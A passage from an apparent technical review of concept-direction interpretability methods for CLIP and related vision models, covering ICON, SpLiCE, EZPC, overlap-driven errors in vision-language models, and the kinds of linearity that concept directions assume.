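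A timestamp and a white box are unrelated, so it makes sense to put their directions at right angles. This is less obvious for "smiling" and "high cheekbones", because smiling raises the cheeks. Putting these two directions at right angles means choosing which one keeps the part they share, or letting training determine it.

### Dividing the credit between correlated concepts

*ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) handles co-occurring concepts without requiring their directions to be perpendicular. It measures how much of the variation in a layer's activations each concept explains after accounting for the other concepts and the outcome the network predicts.

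Suppose a layer's activations depend on a patient's sex but not on income, and sex and income have a correlation of 0.6 in the data. Income alone then appears to explain 0.6² = 36% as much of the variation as sex does, but it explains nothing more once sex is included. A linear probe tests one concept at a time, so it could wrongly suggest that the network relies on income.

If both sex and income affect the activations, some of the variation could belong to either, and the data can't determine the correct split. Rane and colleagues therefore split it by convention. They use partial least squares, which finds combinations of concepts that vary closely with combinations of activations. Within each combination of concepts, they start with the one that has the largest weight and credit each later concept only with the variation that earlier ones left unexplained. This reduces false alarms, but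 a weaker concept that the network uses can lose credit to a stronger one.

ICON needs a value for every concept, and for the outcome, on each image in a held-out set. A few hundred images are usually enough, and the error in simulations levelled off at about 250. If CLIP scores replaced these annotations, ICON would treat an overlap between CLIP's vectors as a correlation in the world. The scores for "dog" and "wolf", for example, would be correlated even if the animals never appeared together.

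ICON worked well in tests where Rane and colleagues knew what a network could have learned. They trained a skin cancer classifier on images without any microscope artefact, then examined it with images in which they had added one mainly to melanomas. The classifier therefore could not have learned to treat the artefact as a sign of melanoma. ICON gave the artefact less than 1% of the importance in the last two layers, however strongly it was correlated with melanoma. A linear probe gave it up to 12%, and two kinds of CAV, one of them computed as a difference of means, also gave it substantial scores.

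One network used brain scans to distinguish binge drinkers from other people with 60.0% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. ICON attributed the network's final layer mainly to sex. When Rane and colleagues retrained the network on a subset of the data in which sex and drinking were uncorrelated, accuracy fell to 53.3%. This drop supports ICON's result, although having less training data may also have lowered accuracy somewhat.

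ICON also reports how much of the variation the listed concepts leave unexplained. In a network that predicted people's age from brain scans, this was about 22% of the variation in the final prediction. Some of it could come from concepts missing from the list, and some from concepts that the network encodes non-linearly.

### SpLiCE: describing an image with a few words

A text encoder can supply thousands of concept directions, often more than the number of dimensions in an embedding. The equations **Kw** = **p** then have infinitely many solutions for the weights **w**. SpLiCE, a method by Bhalla and colleagues, favors solutions with few concepts and no negative weights.

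Bhalla and colleagues build the vocabulary from the most frequent words and two-word phrases in the captions of LAION-400M. They remove pornographic and similar content, then remove entries until no two have a cosine similarity above 0.9, which avoids the worst of the instability described above. They also drop a phrase if its embedding is almost the same as the average of its words' embeddings. The final vocabulary has 10,000 words and 5,000 phrases.

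They then centre the vocabulary and image vectors, using COCO photographs to compute the image average, and scale the results to length one. Without centring, a sum of text vectors with positive weights couldn't closely approximate an image vector. To check whether centring removed useful content, Bhalla and colleagues used SpLiCE to describe the image average. The description included the words "flickr", "posed" and "pics", which suggests that the average mostly represents being a photograph.

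For a centred image **x** and vocabulary vectors **t**₁, **t**₂ and so on, the weights minimise

‖*w*₁**t**₁ + *w*₂**t**₂ + … − **x**‖² + 2λ(*w*₁ + *w*₂ + …)

with no weight below zero. The first part rewards an accurate reconstruction of the image's embedding. The second charges for every bit of weight, so most weights become exactly zero. Bhalla and colleagues usually set λ to between 0.2 and 0.3, which leaves between 5 and 20 concepts per image.

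If the vocabulary contained only "dog" and "wolf", and the cosine between their directions were 0.7, then with λ = 0.25 the photograph of a dog would get a weight of 0.75 for "dog" and 0 for "wolf". The weight for "wolf" is correct, but the penalty has reduced the weight for "dog" from 1 to 0.75. The weights therefore depend on λ and can't be read as amounts of each concept.

SpLiCE can give a concept a weight of zero even when the concept is present in the image. Suppose "yellow" is (1, 0), "fruit" is (0, 1), and "lemon" and a photograph of a lemon are both (0.71, 0.71). SpLiCE could reconstruct the photograph with weights of 0.71 for both "yellow" and "fruit", a total of 1.42, or with a weight of 1 for "lemon". It favours the smaller total, so "yellow" gets a weight of zero although the lemon is yellow. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this is why SpLiCE's descriptions consist mostly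 of nouns.

Negative weights would be hard to interpret because many concepts have no opposite. When Bhalla and colleagues allowed them, the reconstructions became slightly more accurate, but the concepts matched people's captions less well.

### What SpLiCE loses

Bhalla and colleagues replaced CLIP's image embeddings with reconstructions built from 20 to 35 concepts and measured zero-shot accuracy. Accuracy fell from 90% to 86% on Caltech101, from 67% to 66% on SUN397, and from 92% to 83% on VOC 2007, a set of everyday photographs. It stayed at 96% on STL10, a set of object pictures.

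The losses are larger when the vocabulary lacks the right words. Many ImageNet classes are animal breeds and species, such as "red-breasted merganser", and accuracy improved considerably when Bhalla and colleagues added the class names to the vocabulary.

The reconstructed embeddings were not very similar to the originals, and often no more similar than reconstructions from random vectors. Bhalla and colleagues think the missing part has little to do with the picture's content, which would explain why classification still works. But classification only tests what distinguishes the classes, so the missing part could also include content that is hard to put into one or two words, such as how objects are arranged.

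SpLiCE can still be useful for exploring a dataset. For ImageNet's monarch butterflies, it gave a high weight to "lilac flowers", and nearly half of the validation photographs did contain purple flowers. It also listed "doll" among the main concepts for kimonos, although all the photographs showed real people. The "doll" result presumably reflects an association in CLIP, which solving for all the concepts together didn't remove.

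Bhalla and colleagues also set the weights for "glasses" and "eyewear" to zero in the descriptions of celebrity photographs. Zero-shot accuracy fell from 88% to 69% for recognising glasses but only from 97% to 96% for recognising gender, so the edit was fairly specific to glasses in this test.

### EZPC: a concept layer that reproduces CLIP's predictions

SpLiCE has to solve a new optimisation problem for each image. Ozdemir, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts*, instead train one set of concept vectors for all images. Their method, EZPC, projects both the image **x** and the text embedding **t** of a class name onto each concept vector **a**ⱼ, multiplies the two projections, and adds up the products:

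score = Σ (**x** · **a**ⱼ)(**t** · **a**ⱼ)

Each product is that concept's contribution to the score. The concepts are phrases from a language model, 4,751 of them for ImageNet.

The vectors start as CLIP's text embeddings of these phrases, but the method doesn't work with those embeddings. The average cosine between different concept vectors was 0.69, so they share a large component. An image therefore has fairly similar projections onto all of them, and so does a class name. Classes whose names resemble the average phrase tend to get the highest sums, whatever the image shows. In a test with 80 training classes and 20 held-out classes, accuracy was 1.3% on the training classes and 0% on the held-out ones. Assigning every image to the same training class would give the same figures, since 1/80 is 1.25%.

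To fix this, Ozdemir and colleagues train the vectors with two losses. The *matching loss* is the average squared difference between corresponding numbers in the trained vectors and the original phrase embeddings, and is meant to preserve the phrases' meaning. The *reconstruction loss* compares the softmax probabilities from the new scores with those from CLIP's own scores. Training needs images and class names, but no concept labels.

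The table shows the accuracy of three methods, all using the same version of CLIP. Each accuracy figure is the harmonic mean of accuracy on training classes and accuracy on held-out classes, which is low if either is low. The last column shows how often EZPC chose the same class as CLIP.

| Dataset | CLIP | EZPC | SpLiCE | EZPC agrees with CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (small pictures) | 40.8% | 40.3% | 27.0% | 80.3% |
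| ImageNet-100 | 69.3% | 68.2% | 38.9% | 92.9% |
| CUB (bird species) | 47.4% | 46.5% | 7.0% | 84.0% |
| ImageNet, all classes | 53.0% | 48.1% | 30.0% | 72.4% |
| Places365 (scenes) | 36.2% | 35.2% | 28.2% | 79.9% |

EZPC is nearly as accurate as CLIP on four of the five datasets, but it sometimes makes different predictions. On CIFAR-100, the two disagree on about one image in five, even though their accuracy differs by only half a percentage point. When they disagree, EZPC's explanation can't explain CLIP's prediction.

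SpLiCE does much worse in Ozdemir and colleagues' tests than in Bhalla and colleagues' tests. The two groups used different versions of CLIP and mostly different datasets, and Ozdemir and colleagues ran SpLiCE with its default settings. SpLiCE's general vocabulary also puts it at a particular disadvantage with bird species, whereas EZPC's concepts for birds include phrases that a language model wrote for those classes.

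### Do EZPC's concepts keep their meaning?

The reconstruction loss alone matched CLIP's accuracy of 69.3% on ImageNet-100. This is possible because, as in Sammani and colleagues' method, vectors spread evenly in all directions would reproduce the original scores no matter what the vectors represented. Whether the vectors still represent their phrases therefore depends on the matching loss. When Ozdemir and colleagues gave that loss relatively little weight, unrelated concepts appeared in the explanations.

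With the usual weighting, the average cosine between a trained vector and its original phrase embedding was 0.65. Ozdemir and colleagues take this as evidence that the vectors kept their meaning. But the original embeddings of two different phrases had an average cosine of 0.69, so on average a trained vector was less similar to its own phrase than two different phrases were to each other. Each trained vector might still be closer to its own phrase than to any other, which could be checked by comparing it with all the original phrase embeddings.

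The overlap grew during training, with the average cosine between different concept vectors rising from 0.69 to 0.75. Several versions of one idea can therefore contribute to the same prediction. The top concepts for "clock" included "a watch face", "a watch" and "timekeeper". The top concepts for a picture of the sea included "a hammock", which wasn't visible but is associated with beaches.

To test whether the concepts affected CLIP's predictions, Ozdemir and colleagues subtracted the ten largest contributions to a class's score. This changed the prediction for 16.9% of 5,000 images, compared with 1.4% when they removed ten concepts at random. Removing only the largest contribution changed 5.9% of predictions. They interpret this as evidence that CLIP uses the concepts to make its decisions.

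The test doesn't support that conclusion. The score is a sum, so subtracting its ten largest terms will lower it more than subtracting ten random ones, even if the concept labels are meaningless. The test also edits only EZPC's score and leaves CLIP's own calculation unchanged. However, 83% of the predictions stayed the same without the top ten concepts, so those concepts rarely decide a prediction by themselves. On average, 490 concepts made a noticeable contribution to each image's score.

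### Does overlap cause errors?

If two concepts have similar vectors inside a model, the model might confuse them. Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, tested this in the generative models Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL2.5 and Gemma 3. They generated pictures of single coloured shapes, averaged the activations for each combination of colour and shape, such as "purple heart", and subtracted the overall average to get a concept vector. This method needs labelled images, but the labels are already known because the pictures are generated.

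They then showed the models pictures with 2 to 40 shapes and asked whether a particular shape was present. For each picture, they computed the highest cosine between the vector of the shape in the question and the vector of any other shape in the picture. They grouped the pictures by this cosine and calculated the accuracy in each group. The correlation between cosine and accuracy was between −0.90 and −0.97 when the shape was present, and between −0.69 and −0.88 when it was absent. When the picture contained another shape with a similar vector, the models more often missed the shape in the question or reported it when it was absent.

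These correlations are for groups of pictures, so they give little evidence of how well the cosine predicts a single answer. A picture with 40 shapes is also more likely to include a close match than a picture with two, and it may be harder simply because it is crowded. The vectors overlapped most for shapes with the same colour or form, and the models might confuse these shapes because they look alike, even if the overlap itself caused no errors.

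A second task gives somewhat better evidence. The models had to choose which of several coloured squares was most similar to a given colour. Savietto and colleagues measured how far the chosen answer's score was above the others' scores. Cosines between concept vectors predicted this margin with correlations of 0.78 to 0.84, compared with 0.60 to 0.66 for distance around a standard colour wheel. So the vectors contain some information about the models' confidence that is missing from the colour wheel. But the colour wheel is a crude measure of how similar colours look, and a better one might do as well as the vectors. The two measures also predicted which square the models chose about equally well.

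The vectors affect the models' answers. When Savietto and colleagues replaced one colour's component with another's in the activations for real photographs, the models named the new colour 85% to 96% of the time. But this swap changes which concept is present, not how much two concepts overlap. To show that overlap causes errors, one would have to make two vectors more or less similar while leaving the pictures unchanged, and see whether the error rate changed.

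### Which question does a joint score answer?

The projection onto "striped" is the same whichever other concepts are on the list, but the joint weight for "striped" depends on them because it measures how much "striped" adds to a description that already includes them. Adding "zebra" to the list may reduce the weight for "striped" to zero in a photograph of a zebra, even though the stripes are still visible.

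The projection and a contrast between two prompts are therefore better for sorting photographs by how striped they are. A joint score could rank a zebra below a faintly striped shirt because the vocabulary has a word for zebras but not for that kind of shirt. A joint score is more useful for deciding between a few easily confused concepts, such as "dog" and "wolf". There, a short, fixed list is safer than a vocabulary of thousands because the researcher can check the cosines between the concepts and remove near-synonyms.

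The problem is smaller when all the images show the same kind of thing. Bhalla and colleagues decomposed photographs of cars from 1991 to 2012 and compared the average weights for "yellow" and "convertible" in each year with the actual shares of yellow cars and convertibles. The trends generally matched closely, perhaps because few words could replace "yellow" in a picture of a car the way "lemon" can in a picture of fruit.

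It can also help to compute both the projection and the joint weight. If a photograph has a high projection onto "striped" but a joint weight of zero for that concept, one can check which concept received the weight instead. If it was "zebra", the photograph probably does show stripes. If it was "spotted", the high projection may come only from the overlap between the two directions.

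## What does treating a concept as a direction assume, and does it hold?

The *linear representation hypothesis* is the idea that neural networks represent concepts as directions in activation space. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) counted 447 papers from 2025 that use the term. Many of them assume the hypothesis to justify a method without testing it. "Linear" can mean at least three things, and a direction that is linear in one sense can fail at a task that requires a different sense.

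### Three meanings of "linear"

Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026) distinguish the three in *Do vision models know that three is three?*. In the notation used here, a context *c* is everything in an image apart from the concept, **a**(*c*, 0) is the activation for that image without the concept, and **a**(*c*, 1) is the activation with the concept added.

*Linear separability* means that a flat boundary can divide the activations with the concept from those without it. There must be a vector **w** and a number *b* such that, for every context,

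**w** · **a**(*c*, 1) + *b* > 0 and **w** · **a**(*c*, 0) + *b* < 0

*Directional linearity* means that adding the concept moves the activation in the same direction in every context:

**a**(*c*, 1) − **a**(*c*, 0) = α(*c*) **v**

The vector **v** is the same everywhere, but the distance α(*c*) can vary. (Sonthalia and colleagues let α be any real number. A negative one would reverse the direction, so α is positive here.)

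*Additive linearity* means that the distance is the same too:

**a**(*c*, 1) − **a**(*c*, 0) = **v**

*Linear Spaces of Meanings* (Trager, Perera and colleagues, 2023) proves that this is equivalent to writing every activation as a sum of one vector for each part, such as one for "striped" plus one for "shirt". The activations for a plain shirt, a striped shirt, a plain dress and a striped dress then form a parallelogram.

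Additive linearity implies directional linearity, but neither guarantees separability. Suppose an activation is a single number, which is 0 for plain shirts, 1 for striped shirts, 5 for plain dresses and 6 for striped dresses. Stripes always add 1, yet no threshold separates the striped clothes (1 and 6) from the plain ones (0 and 5).

### A boundary without a shared direction

Separability doesn't guarantee a shared direction either. Suppose that in one context the concept moves the activation from (0, 0) to (1, 0), and in another from (3, −3) to (3, −2). The line *x* + *y* = 0.5 separates presence from absence perfectly, because *x* + *y* is 0 without the concept and 1 with it. But the two shifts, (1, 0) and (0, 1), are at right angles.

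A linear SVM fitted to these four points gives the direction (1, 1), and so does the difference of means. This direction is 45 degrees away from the concept's effect in each context, even though the two methods agree and the accuracy is perfect.

The problem appears when someone uses the direction to edit an activation. Adding the first context's shift to the second context's starting point gives (4, −3). The classifier would still detect the concept, because 4 − 3 = 1. But a real image with the concept would be at (3, −2), and the rest of the network might respond differently to the two points.

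### Which use needs which property?

| Use of a concept direction | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Deciding from a score whether the concept is present | Linear separability, and a text direction close to the normal of a separating boundary |
| Using a direction from one context in another | Directional linearity |
| Comparing scores between contexts | Directional linearity, and contexts with the same score when the concept is absent |
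| Adding or removing a concept | Additive linearity |

When contexts have different starting scores, comparing raw scores can give the wrong answer even if the direction is right. In the example with single numbers, a plain dress scores 5 and a striped shirt only 1. Subtracting the average dress score from each dress's score, and the average shirt score from each shirt's, would fix this as long as both groups contain the same share of striped items.

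Adding or removing a concept requires knowing how far to move the activation as well as in which direction. If stripes shift the activation by 1 for shirts and by 3 for dresses, a step of 1 gives a plain dress only a third of the right change. Solving for the weights of several overlapping concepts at once also relies on additive linearity, because it treats the activation as a weighted sum of concept directions.

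### Why might CLIP's embeddings be additive?

CLIP's text encoder processes all the words in "a red car" together, so the phrase's embedding doesn't have to be the sum of a "red" part and a "car" part. Trager and colleagues show when CLIP's training would lead to such sums anyway.

For a given image **x**, CLIP's softmax gives each caption **t** a probability proportional to e^(*s* **t** · **x**), where *s* is the common factor that multiplies the cosines. If **t** is the sum of a colour vector and an object vector, this becomes a product:

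e^(*s* **t**(colour) · **x**) × e^(*s* **t**(object) · **x**)

For that image, "red" is then more probable than "blue" by the same ratio whether the caption mentions a car or a house, so colour and object are independent given the image. Conversely, Trager and colleagues prove that the text embeddings must be additive if the parts of the caption are independent given each image under the model and the image embeddings span the whole space.

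This is plausible for red cars and red houses, but less so for "a green house", where the second word changes the meaning of the first.

Trager and colleagues also prove a version with a weaker condition. The model only has to rank the colours in the same order for every object, and the objects in the same order for every colour, but this must hold for image vectors pointing in every direction. Real image embeddings occupy a narrow cone, so CLIP could rank colours consistently for all of them without additive text embeddings.

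### SpLiCE's conditions

SpLiCE, which describes an image as a weighted sum of a few words, needs more than additive linearity. Bhalla and colleagues list four conditions that together guarantee such a description:

- Each image or text contains only a few of all the possible concepts.
- The embedding depends on those concepts and not on things like lighting, camera position or the choice between synonyms.
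- The embedding is linear in the amounts of the concepts, so it equals the sum of each concept's vector multiplied by its amount.
- The image encoder and the text encoder give the same embedding for the same concepts.

If all four assumptions hold, the text encoder's vector for "dog" is also the vector that a dog contributes to an image, and only a few such vectors have non-zero weights.

Bhalla and colleagues don't claim that the conditions hold exactly. The modality gap violates the last one, so SpLiCE centres the embeddings. Linearity can't hold exactly either, because CLIP scales every embedding to length one. Under linearity, doubling the amount of everything in the image would double the embedding, but the scaling cancels the change. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so SpLiCE may still work where they fail. Bhalla and colleagues consider linearity the most critical of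 the four and tested it directly.

### Does CLIP add up two pictures?

They placed one picture in the top left quarter of a blank image and another in the bottom right quarter. They embedded both pictures separately and then the combined image, and looked for the two weights that best satisfied

*w*₁**x**₁ + *w*₂**x**₂ = **x**₁₂

For text, they simply put one caption after another.

| Data | First weight | Second weight | Cosine of the weighted sum with the real embedding |
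|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet pictures | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.76 |
| CIFAR-100 pictures | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.75 |
| MIT States pictures | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.76 |
| COCO captions | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.88 |

Weights close to 0.5 suggest that CLIP roughly averages the two inputs. But any inputs would show some of this agreement, because embeddings of the same modality share a large common part. Liang and colleagues measured an average cosine of 0.47 between two random photographs. With that cosine, an unrelated third photograph would get weights of about 0.32 and a cosine of about 0.55 in this test. The picture results are clearly better than that.

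The caption results are harder to judge. Goodge and colleagues found a cosine of about 0.75 between class names and other texts. If unrelated captions are that similar to each other, an unrelated third caption would get weights of 0.43 and a cosine of 0.80, which is not much lower than the measured 0.88.

The test also combines whole pictures, whereas concept directions usually describe an attribute of an object, such as the stripes on a shirt. Adding an attribute to an object may work differently from putting two objects side by side.

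### Ideal words

Trager and colleagues embedded prompts such as "an image of a wet dog" for every combination of an attribute and an object. The vector for "wet" is the average embedding of all the prompts that contain it, minus the average embedding of all the prompts. They call this vector an *ideal word* because it works best as part of a sum and usually differs from the embedding of the word "wet" itself. The calculation resembles averaging over templates, with the objects in place of the templates.

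For each image, they then chose the attribute and object whose ideal words had the highest dot products with the image's embedding. They compared this method with using the full prompts and with using separate prompts for the attribute and the object. They tested on two datasets, MIT States and UT Zappos, the second of which is a collection of shoe photographs.

| Dataset | Text vectors used | Both correct | Attribute correct | Object correct |
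|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT States | Full prompts | 7.7% | 16.2% | 47.8% |
| MIT States | Separate prompts | 10.0% | 19.3% | 49.3% |
| MIT States | Ideal words | 11.5% | 21.4% | 50.8% |
| UT Zappos | Full prompts | 12.4% | 17.1% | 55.7% |
| UT Zappos | Separate prompts | 8.4% | 10.3% | 51.0% |
| UT Zappos | Ideal words | 10.8% | 19.2% | 55.3% |

On MIT States, 360 ideal words did better than 28,175 full prompts, so forcing the text embeddings to be additive did not hurt performance there. Averaging may have removed some of the noise in individual prompts. But accuracy was low, which limits what we can conclude. The full prompts already identified most attributes incorrectly, so there was little information about particular combinations for the sums to lose.

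Ideal words also helped reduce unwanted associations without any labelled images. To classify birds as landbirds or waterbirds, Trager and colleagues averaged each class's prompt over descriptions of land and water backgrounds. This raised accuracy in the lowest-scoring group of images from 45.3% to 64.6%. For classifying hair as blond or dark, averaging over male and female descriptions raised the lowest group's accuracy from 72.8% to 83.9%, but average accuracy fell from 87.6% to 85.5%.

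The same paper also tested whether a shift measured in images would work in text. The task was to find a picture of a particular garment in a situation described in words, such as someone wearing it on a couch. The method averages the embeddings of five photographs of the garment, subtracts the average for garments of that type, and adds the difference to the embedding of the description. The score, which is 100 if the right picture always comes first, rose from 17.6 with the description alone to 37.0. Without subtracting the average for the type, it reached only 22.1. The method needs photographs of the garment, but the result shows that a difference between images can be useful among text embeddings even though image and text embeddings lie far apart.

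### Objects add up, but their attributes don't fully

An embedding must contain more than a sum of concept vectors. That sum would be the same for "a red cube and a blue sphere" and "a blue cube and a red sphere", but Koishigarina and colleagues found that linear probes can tell such scenes apart.

In *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026) looked for it in scenes with two objects. They estimated one vector for each complete object, such as "red cube", and one for each concept, such as "red", by averaging the embeddings of the scenes that contained it. Then they measured how much of the variance in the scene embeddings was explained by sums of object vectors and by sums of concept vectors. The table gives the results for pictures and captions of animals, with separate vectors for the two positions in the scene.

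| Embeddings | Sum of objects | Sum of concepts |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP images | 84% | 71% |
| Untrained image encoder | 53% | 34% |
| CLIP text | 92% | 84% |
| Untrained text encoder | 69% | 56% |

Without separate vectors for each position, the sum of object vectors still explained 75% of the variance in CLIP's image embeddings, but the sum of concept vectors explained only 30%. The untrained encoders show that some of this additivity comes from the architecture and the design of the scenes.

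When Uselis and colleagues subtracted the concept vectors from CLIP's image embeddings, a probe's accuracy fell from 94% to 5% at identifying single concepts, but only from 96% to 85% at identifying whole objects. Subtracting the object vectors destroyed accuracy on both tasks. The information about which attributes belong together is therefore in the part of the embedding that a sum of concept vectors leaves out.

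Editing works well with object vectors. In tests on simple shapes, subtracting one object's vector and adding that of an object that differed in one attribute nearly always gave an embedding that matched the intended scene. Even vectors estimated from pictures of a single object retrieved the right two-object scene 97% of the time.

It is difficult to construct the vector for a combination nobody has measured. Uselis and colleagues trained small neural networks to predict a scene's embedding from a list of its attributes, then tested them on objects with new combinations of attributes. For CLIP's image embeddings, probes recognised the correct objects in the predicted embeddings less than 20% of the time, although they recognised the individual concepts well. So one can't reliably build the vector for a red cube from those for "red" and "cube". For a picture with several objects, adding the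 difference between "red" and "blue" is also ambiguous, because it doesn't specify which object should change colour.

Not all embeddings have this limit. When Uselis and colleagues trained similar models from scratch on enough artificial scenes, the models recognised new combinations almost perfectly. The models' embeddings were close to a sum of concept vectors plus the element-by-element product of those vectors. Unlike a sum, a product can systematically give each combination its own vector.

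### Does recognising new combinations require linearity?

*Compositional generalisation* means recognising familiar parts in new combinations, such as a striped bicycle after training on striped clothes and plain bicycles. In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) argue that a model can do this reliably only if its embeddings are additive and the shifts for different concepts are at right angles.

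They consider *k* concepts, each either present or absent, and an encoder that gives every one of the 2^*k* combinations a fixed vector. Someone trains a linear classifier for each concept on some of the combinations, using gradient descent and the usual classification loss. The argument applies to two kinds of training set. One contains just over half of all combinations. The other contains a starting combination and the *k* combinations that differ from it in a single concept. The result must meet three requirements:

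- *Divisibility*: for every combination, there is some vector that the classifiers would assign to it.
- *Transferability*: whichever permitted training set one uses, the classifiers are right about all the combinations.
- *Stability*: classifiers trained on different permitted sets give every image the same probabilities.

The proof relies on gradient descent on this loss approaching the boundary with the widest margin. Stability requires every training point to be equally close to that boundary, so changing any other concept must not affect the score for "striped". Each concept therefore adds a fixed vector, and the vectors for different concepts are at right angles.

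Additivity alone isn't enough. Suppose stripes add (1, 0) to an activation and brightness adds (0.6, 1). A classifier for stripes is trained on a plain dark picture at (0, 0), a striped dark one at (1, 0) and a striped bright one at (1.6, 1). The boundary with the widest margin is the line where the first coordinate is 0.5. A plain bright picture would be at (0.6, 1), so the classifier would wrongly label it striped. If brightness added (0, 1) instead, the plain bright picture would be at (0, 1) and the classifier would label it correctly.

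The result in this example also depends on the training procedure. The direction (1, −0.6) gives every plain picture a score of 0 and every striped one a score of 1, so a linear classifier can solve the task perfectly without right angles. Widest-margin training on those three pictures finds a different direction. A text encoder might supply one like (1, −0.6), since nobody refits CLIP's prompt vectors to each small set of pictures.

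The conclusion also applies only to a model that generalises perfectly from every permitted training set, which current models don't do. Uselis and colleagues call stability an idealisation. They also prove the converse, that additive embeddings with right angles between concepts are sufficient under the same conditions.

A related result assumes only that linear classifiers are right about every combination of concepts. The embedding must then have at least one dimension for each concept that can combine freely with all the others. CLIP's 512 dimensions therefore can't represent every combination of SpLiCE's 15,000 words and phrases in this way. SpLiCE avoids this limit by assuming that only a few of them apply to each image.

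### How close do real models come?

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh measured these properties in CLIP and SigLIP, and in DINO, a family of image encoders trained without text. They used three sets of generated or controlled images in which attributes such as shape, size and position vary independently. Before measuring additivity, they kept only the part of each embedding that linear classifiers used to predict those attributes, and rescaled it so that a few strong directions wouldn't dominate.

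A sum of concept vectors explained about 40% to 60% of the variance, compared with 12% to 42% for a random baseline, so a large part of the embedding isn't additive. Directions for the same concept had an average similarity of 0.53 to 0.55, while directions for different concepts had an average cosine of 0.09 to 0.12. In an untrained network, the cosine between different concepts was 0.32, so training seems to bring their directions closer to right angles.

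They then trained classifiers on 10% of the combinations and tested them on new combinations. Models with more additive embeddings recognised these more accurately on all three datasets. This fits the theory, although better training might improve both additivity and accuracy for some other reason.

The vectors for the values of an ordered concept, such as size or horizontal position, spanned at most four dimensions and often no more than two. When they span more than one dimension, the values may lie on a curve, which a single direction from "small" to "large" would only approximate.

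### Is "three" the same direction for digits and fingers?

A more direct test of directional linearity is to measure a concept's shift in one visual setting and check whether the same shift appears in another. Sonthalia and colleagues did this for 46 image encoders and ten changes of concept. For example, they tested the change from two to three with handwritten digits, raised fingers, rendered spheres and dots.

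Any two photographs of hands differ in more than the number of raised fingers, so Sonthalia and colleagues paired each image of two raised fingers with an image of three from the same setting. They chose the pairs to minimise the total distance between paired embeddings. They then compared each pair's shift, the difference between its two embeddings, with the average of the other shifts from the same setting and with the average shift from each of the other settings. As a baseline, they used shifts between randomly chosen images.

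The table shows how often the average cosine was significantly above this baseline.

| Change | Same setting | Different settings |
|---|---|---|
| Dog to horse | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Young to old | 100.0% | 94.6% |
| Foggy to sunny | 99.6% | 85.5% |
| Ancient to modern | 100.0% | 81.7% |
| Bright to dark | 99.5% | 77.2% |
| Ripe to unripe | 100.0% | 68.5% |
| Clean to dirty | 99.5% | 51.8% |
| Two to three | 100.0% | 46.9% |
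| Cooked to raw | 97.8% | 44.7% |
| Dry to wet | 97.8% | 18.3% |
| All tests | 99.1% | 52.2% |

Nearly every model had a consistent direction within each setting, but only about half of the tests showed any sign of that direction in another setting. Sonthalia and colleagues call this *fragmented linearity*. Fragmentation was rare for dogs and horses, whose shapes remain recognisable in photographs and sketches, and more common when the settings shared few visible features.

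CLIP did better than most. In one CLIP model, the change from two to three differed significantly from the baseline in all 12 comparisons between settings, compared with 4 of 12 in a supervised network.

But a significant cosine can still be small. For that CLIP model, the average cosine was 0.66 within a setting and 0.19 between settings. Individual shifts are noisy because the paired images also differ in other ways. Dividing 0.19 by 0.66 roughly corrects for this noise and suggests that the underlying directions have a cosine of about 0.29, or an angle of about 73 degrees. That is far from the single shared direction the definition requires.

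A prompt difference such as "three objects" minus "two objects" gives the same direction for every setting. If the four settings' directions all have cosines of 0.29 with one another, the best single direction has a cosine of 0.68 with each. That direction could still help detect the change, but it would miss much of the shift in every setting. Sonthalia and colleagues tested only directions from labelled images, so the direction from text might be worse than the best single direction.

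They did check whether the directions could classify images from other settings, and accuracy was higher in models whose directions agreed more across settings. They used five labelled images per class to estimate the midpoint between the two classes separately in each new setting. This corrects for differences in the starting score between settings, which a shared direction alone wouldn't do.

The results may understate the agreement for some concepts. The test used 100 images per class and setting for counting but only 30 for attributes such as wetness, so it was less able to detect weak agreement for attributes. For all ten concepts, models with more consistent directions within settings also tended to have more agreement between settings. This trend is encouraging for stronger models, but it doesn't show that improving consistency within settings would improve agreement between them.

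### Linear in which model, layer, concept and dataset?

CLIP can have a shared direction for "dog" but not for "wet", so whether it is linear depends on the concept. Lee and colleagues make this argument about the linear representation hypothesis as a whole. The strong version, that networks represent all features as directions, has counterexamples, such as some language models' representation of the days of the week on a circle. The weak version, that this is true of some features, is almost impossible to refute, because its defenders can say that any exception isn't one of those features.

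They propose that a claim should name one model, one layer, one feature and one dataset. Their examples show that changing any of these can change the answer:

- A linear probe on a network that plays the board game Othello was only 62% to 75% accurate at telling black pieces from white ones. It was 99% accurate at telling the current player's pieces from the opponent's.
- An early set of word vectors, GloVe, solved 75% of the analogies in one test by adding and subtracting vectors, but fewer than 30% in a larger one.
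- In language models, linear probes and edits often work best at middle layers, although the existing mathematical arguments for linearity apply to the last layer.

Concept activation vectors for images vary in similar ways. Wenkmann and Garreau cite earlier work in which a concept's direction changed with the layer, the set of example images and the concept's position in the picture.

Lee and colleagues also want researchers to specify in each claim whether the feature is merely readable or the model uses it. They call a feature linearly represented if a linear readout predicts it with an error below a chosen limit. That definition doesn't require the concept to cause the same shift in every context, so the example with two shifts at right angles would meet it. Researchers who claim to have found a concept direction should therefore also state which kind of linearity they mean.

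A testable claim might be that, in the final layer of a particular CLIP model, going from two to three shifts the representation in the same direction for photographs of hands as for handwritten digits. Evidence for this wouldn't justify using the direction at an earlier layer, or in a ResNet linked to CLIP by a linear map.

### Non-linear alternatives

Some concepts can't be single directions. Suppose the activations for grey objects are at (0, 0) and those for red, green, blue and yellow objects are at (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). "Colourful" then means being far from the centre. No flat boundary separates colourful objects from grey ones, and adding colour moves the activation in a different direction for each hue.

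*Concept Activation Regions* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) replaces the direction with a region. The method fits a kernel SVM, which scores an activation by its similarity to the examples. With a common choice of similarity, the score is

Σ βᵢ e^(−γ‖**a** − **a**ᵢ‖²) + *b*

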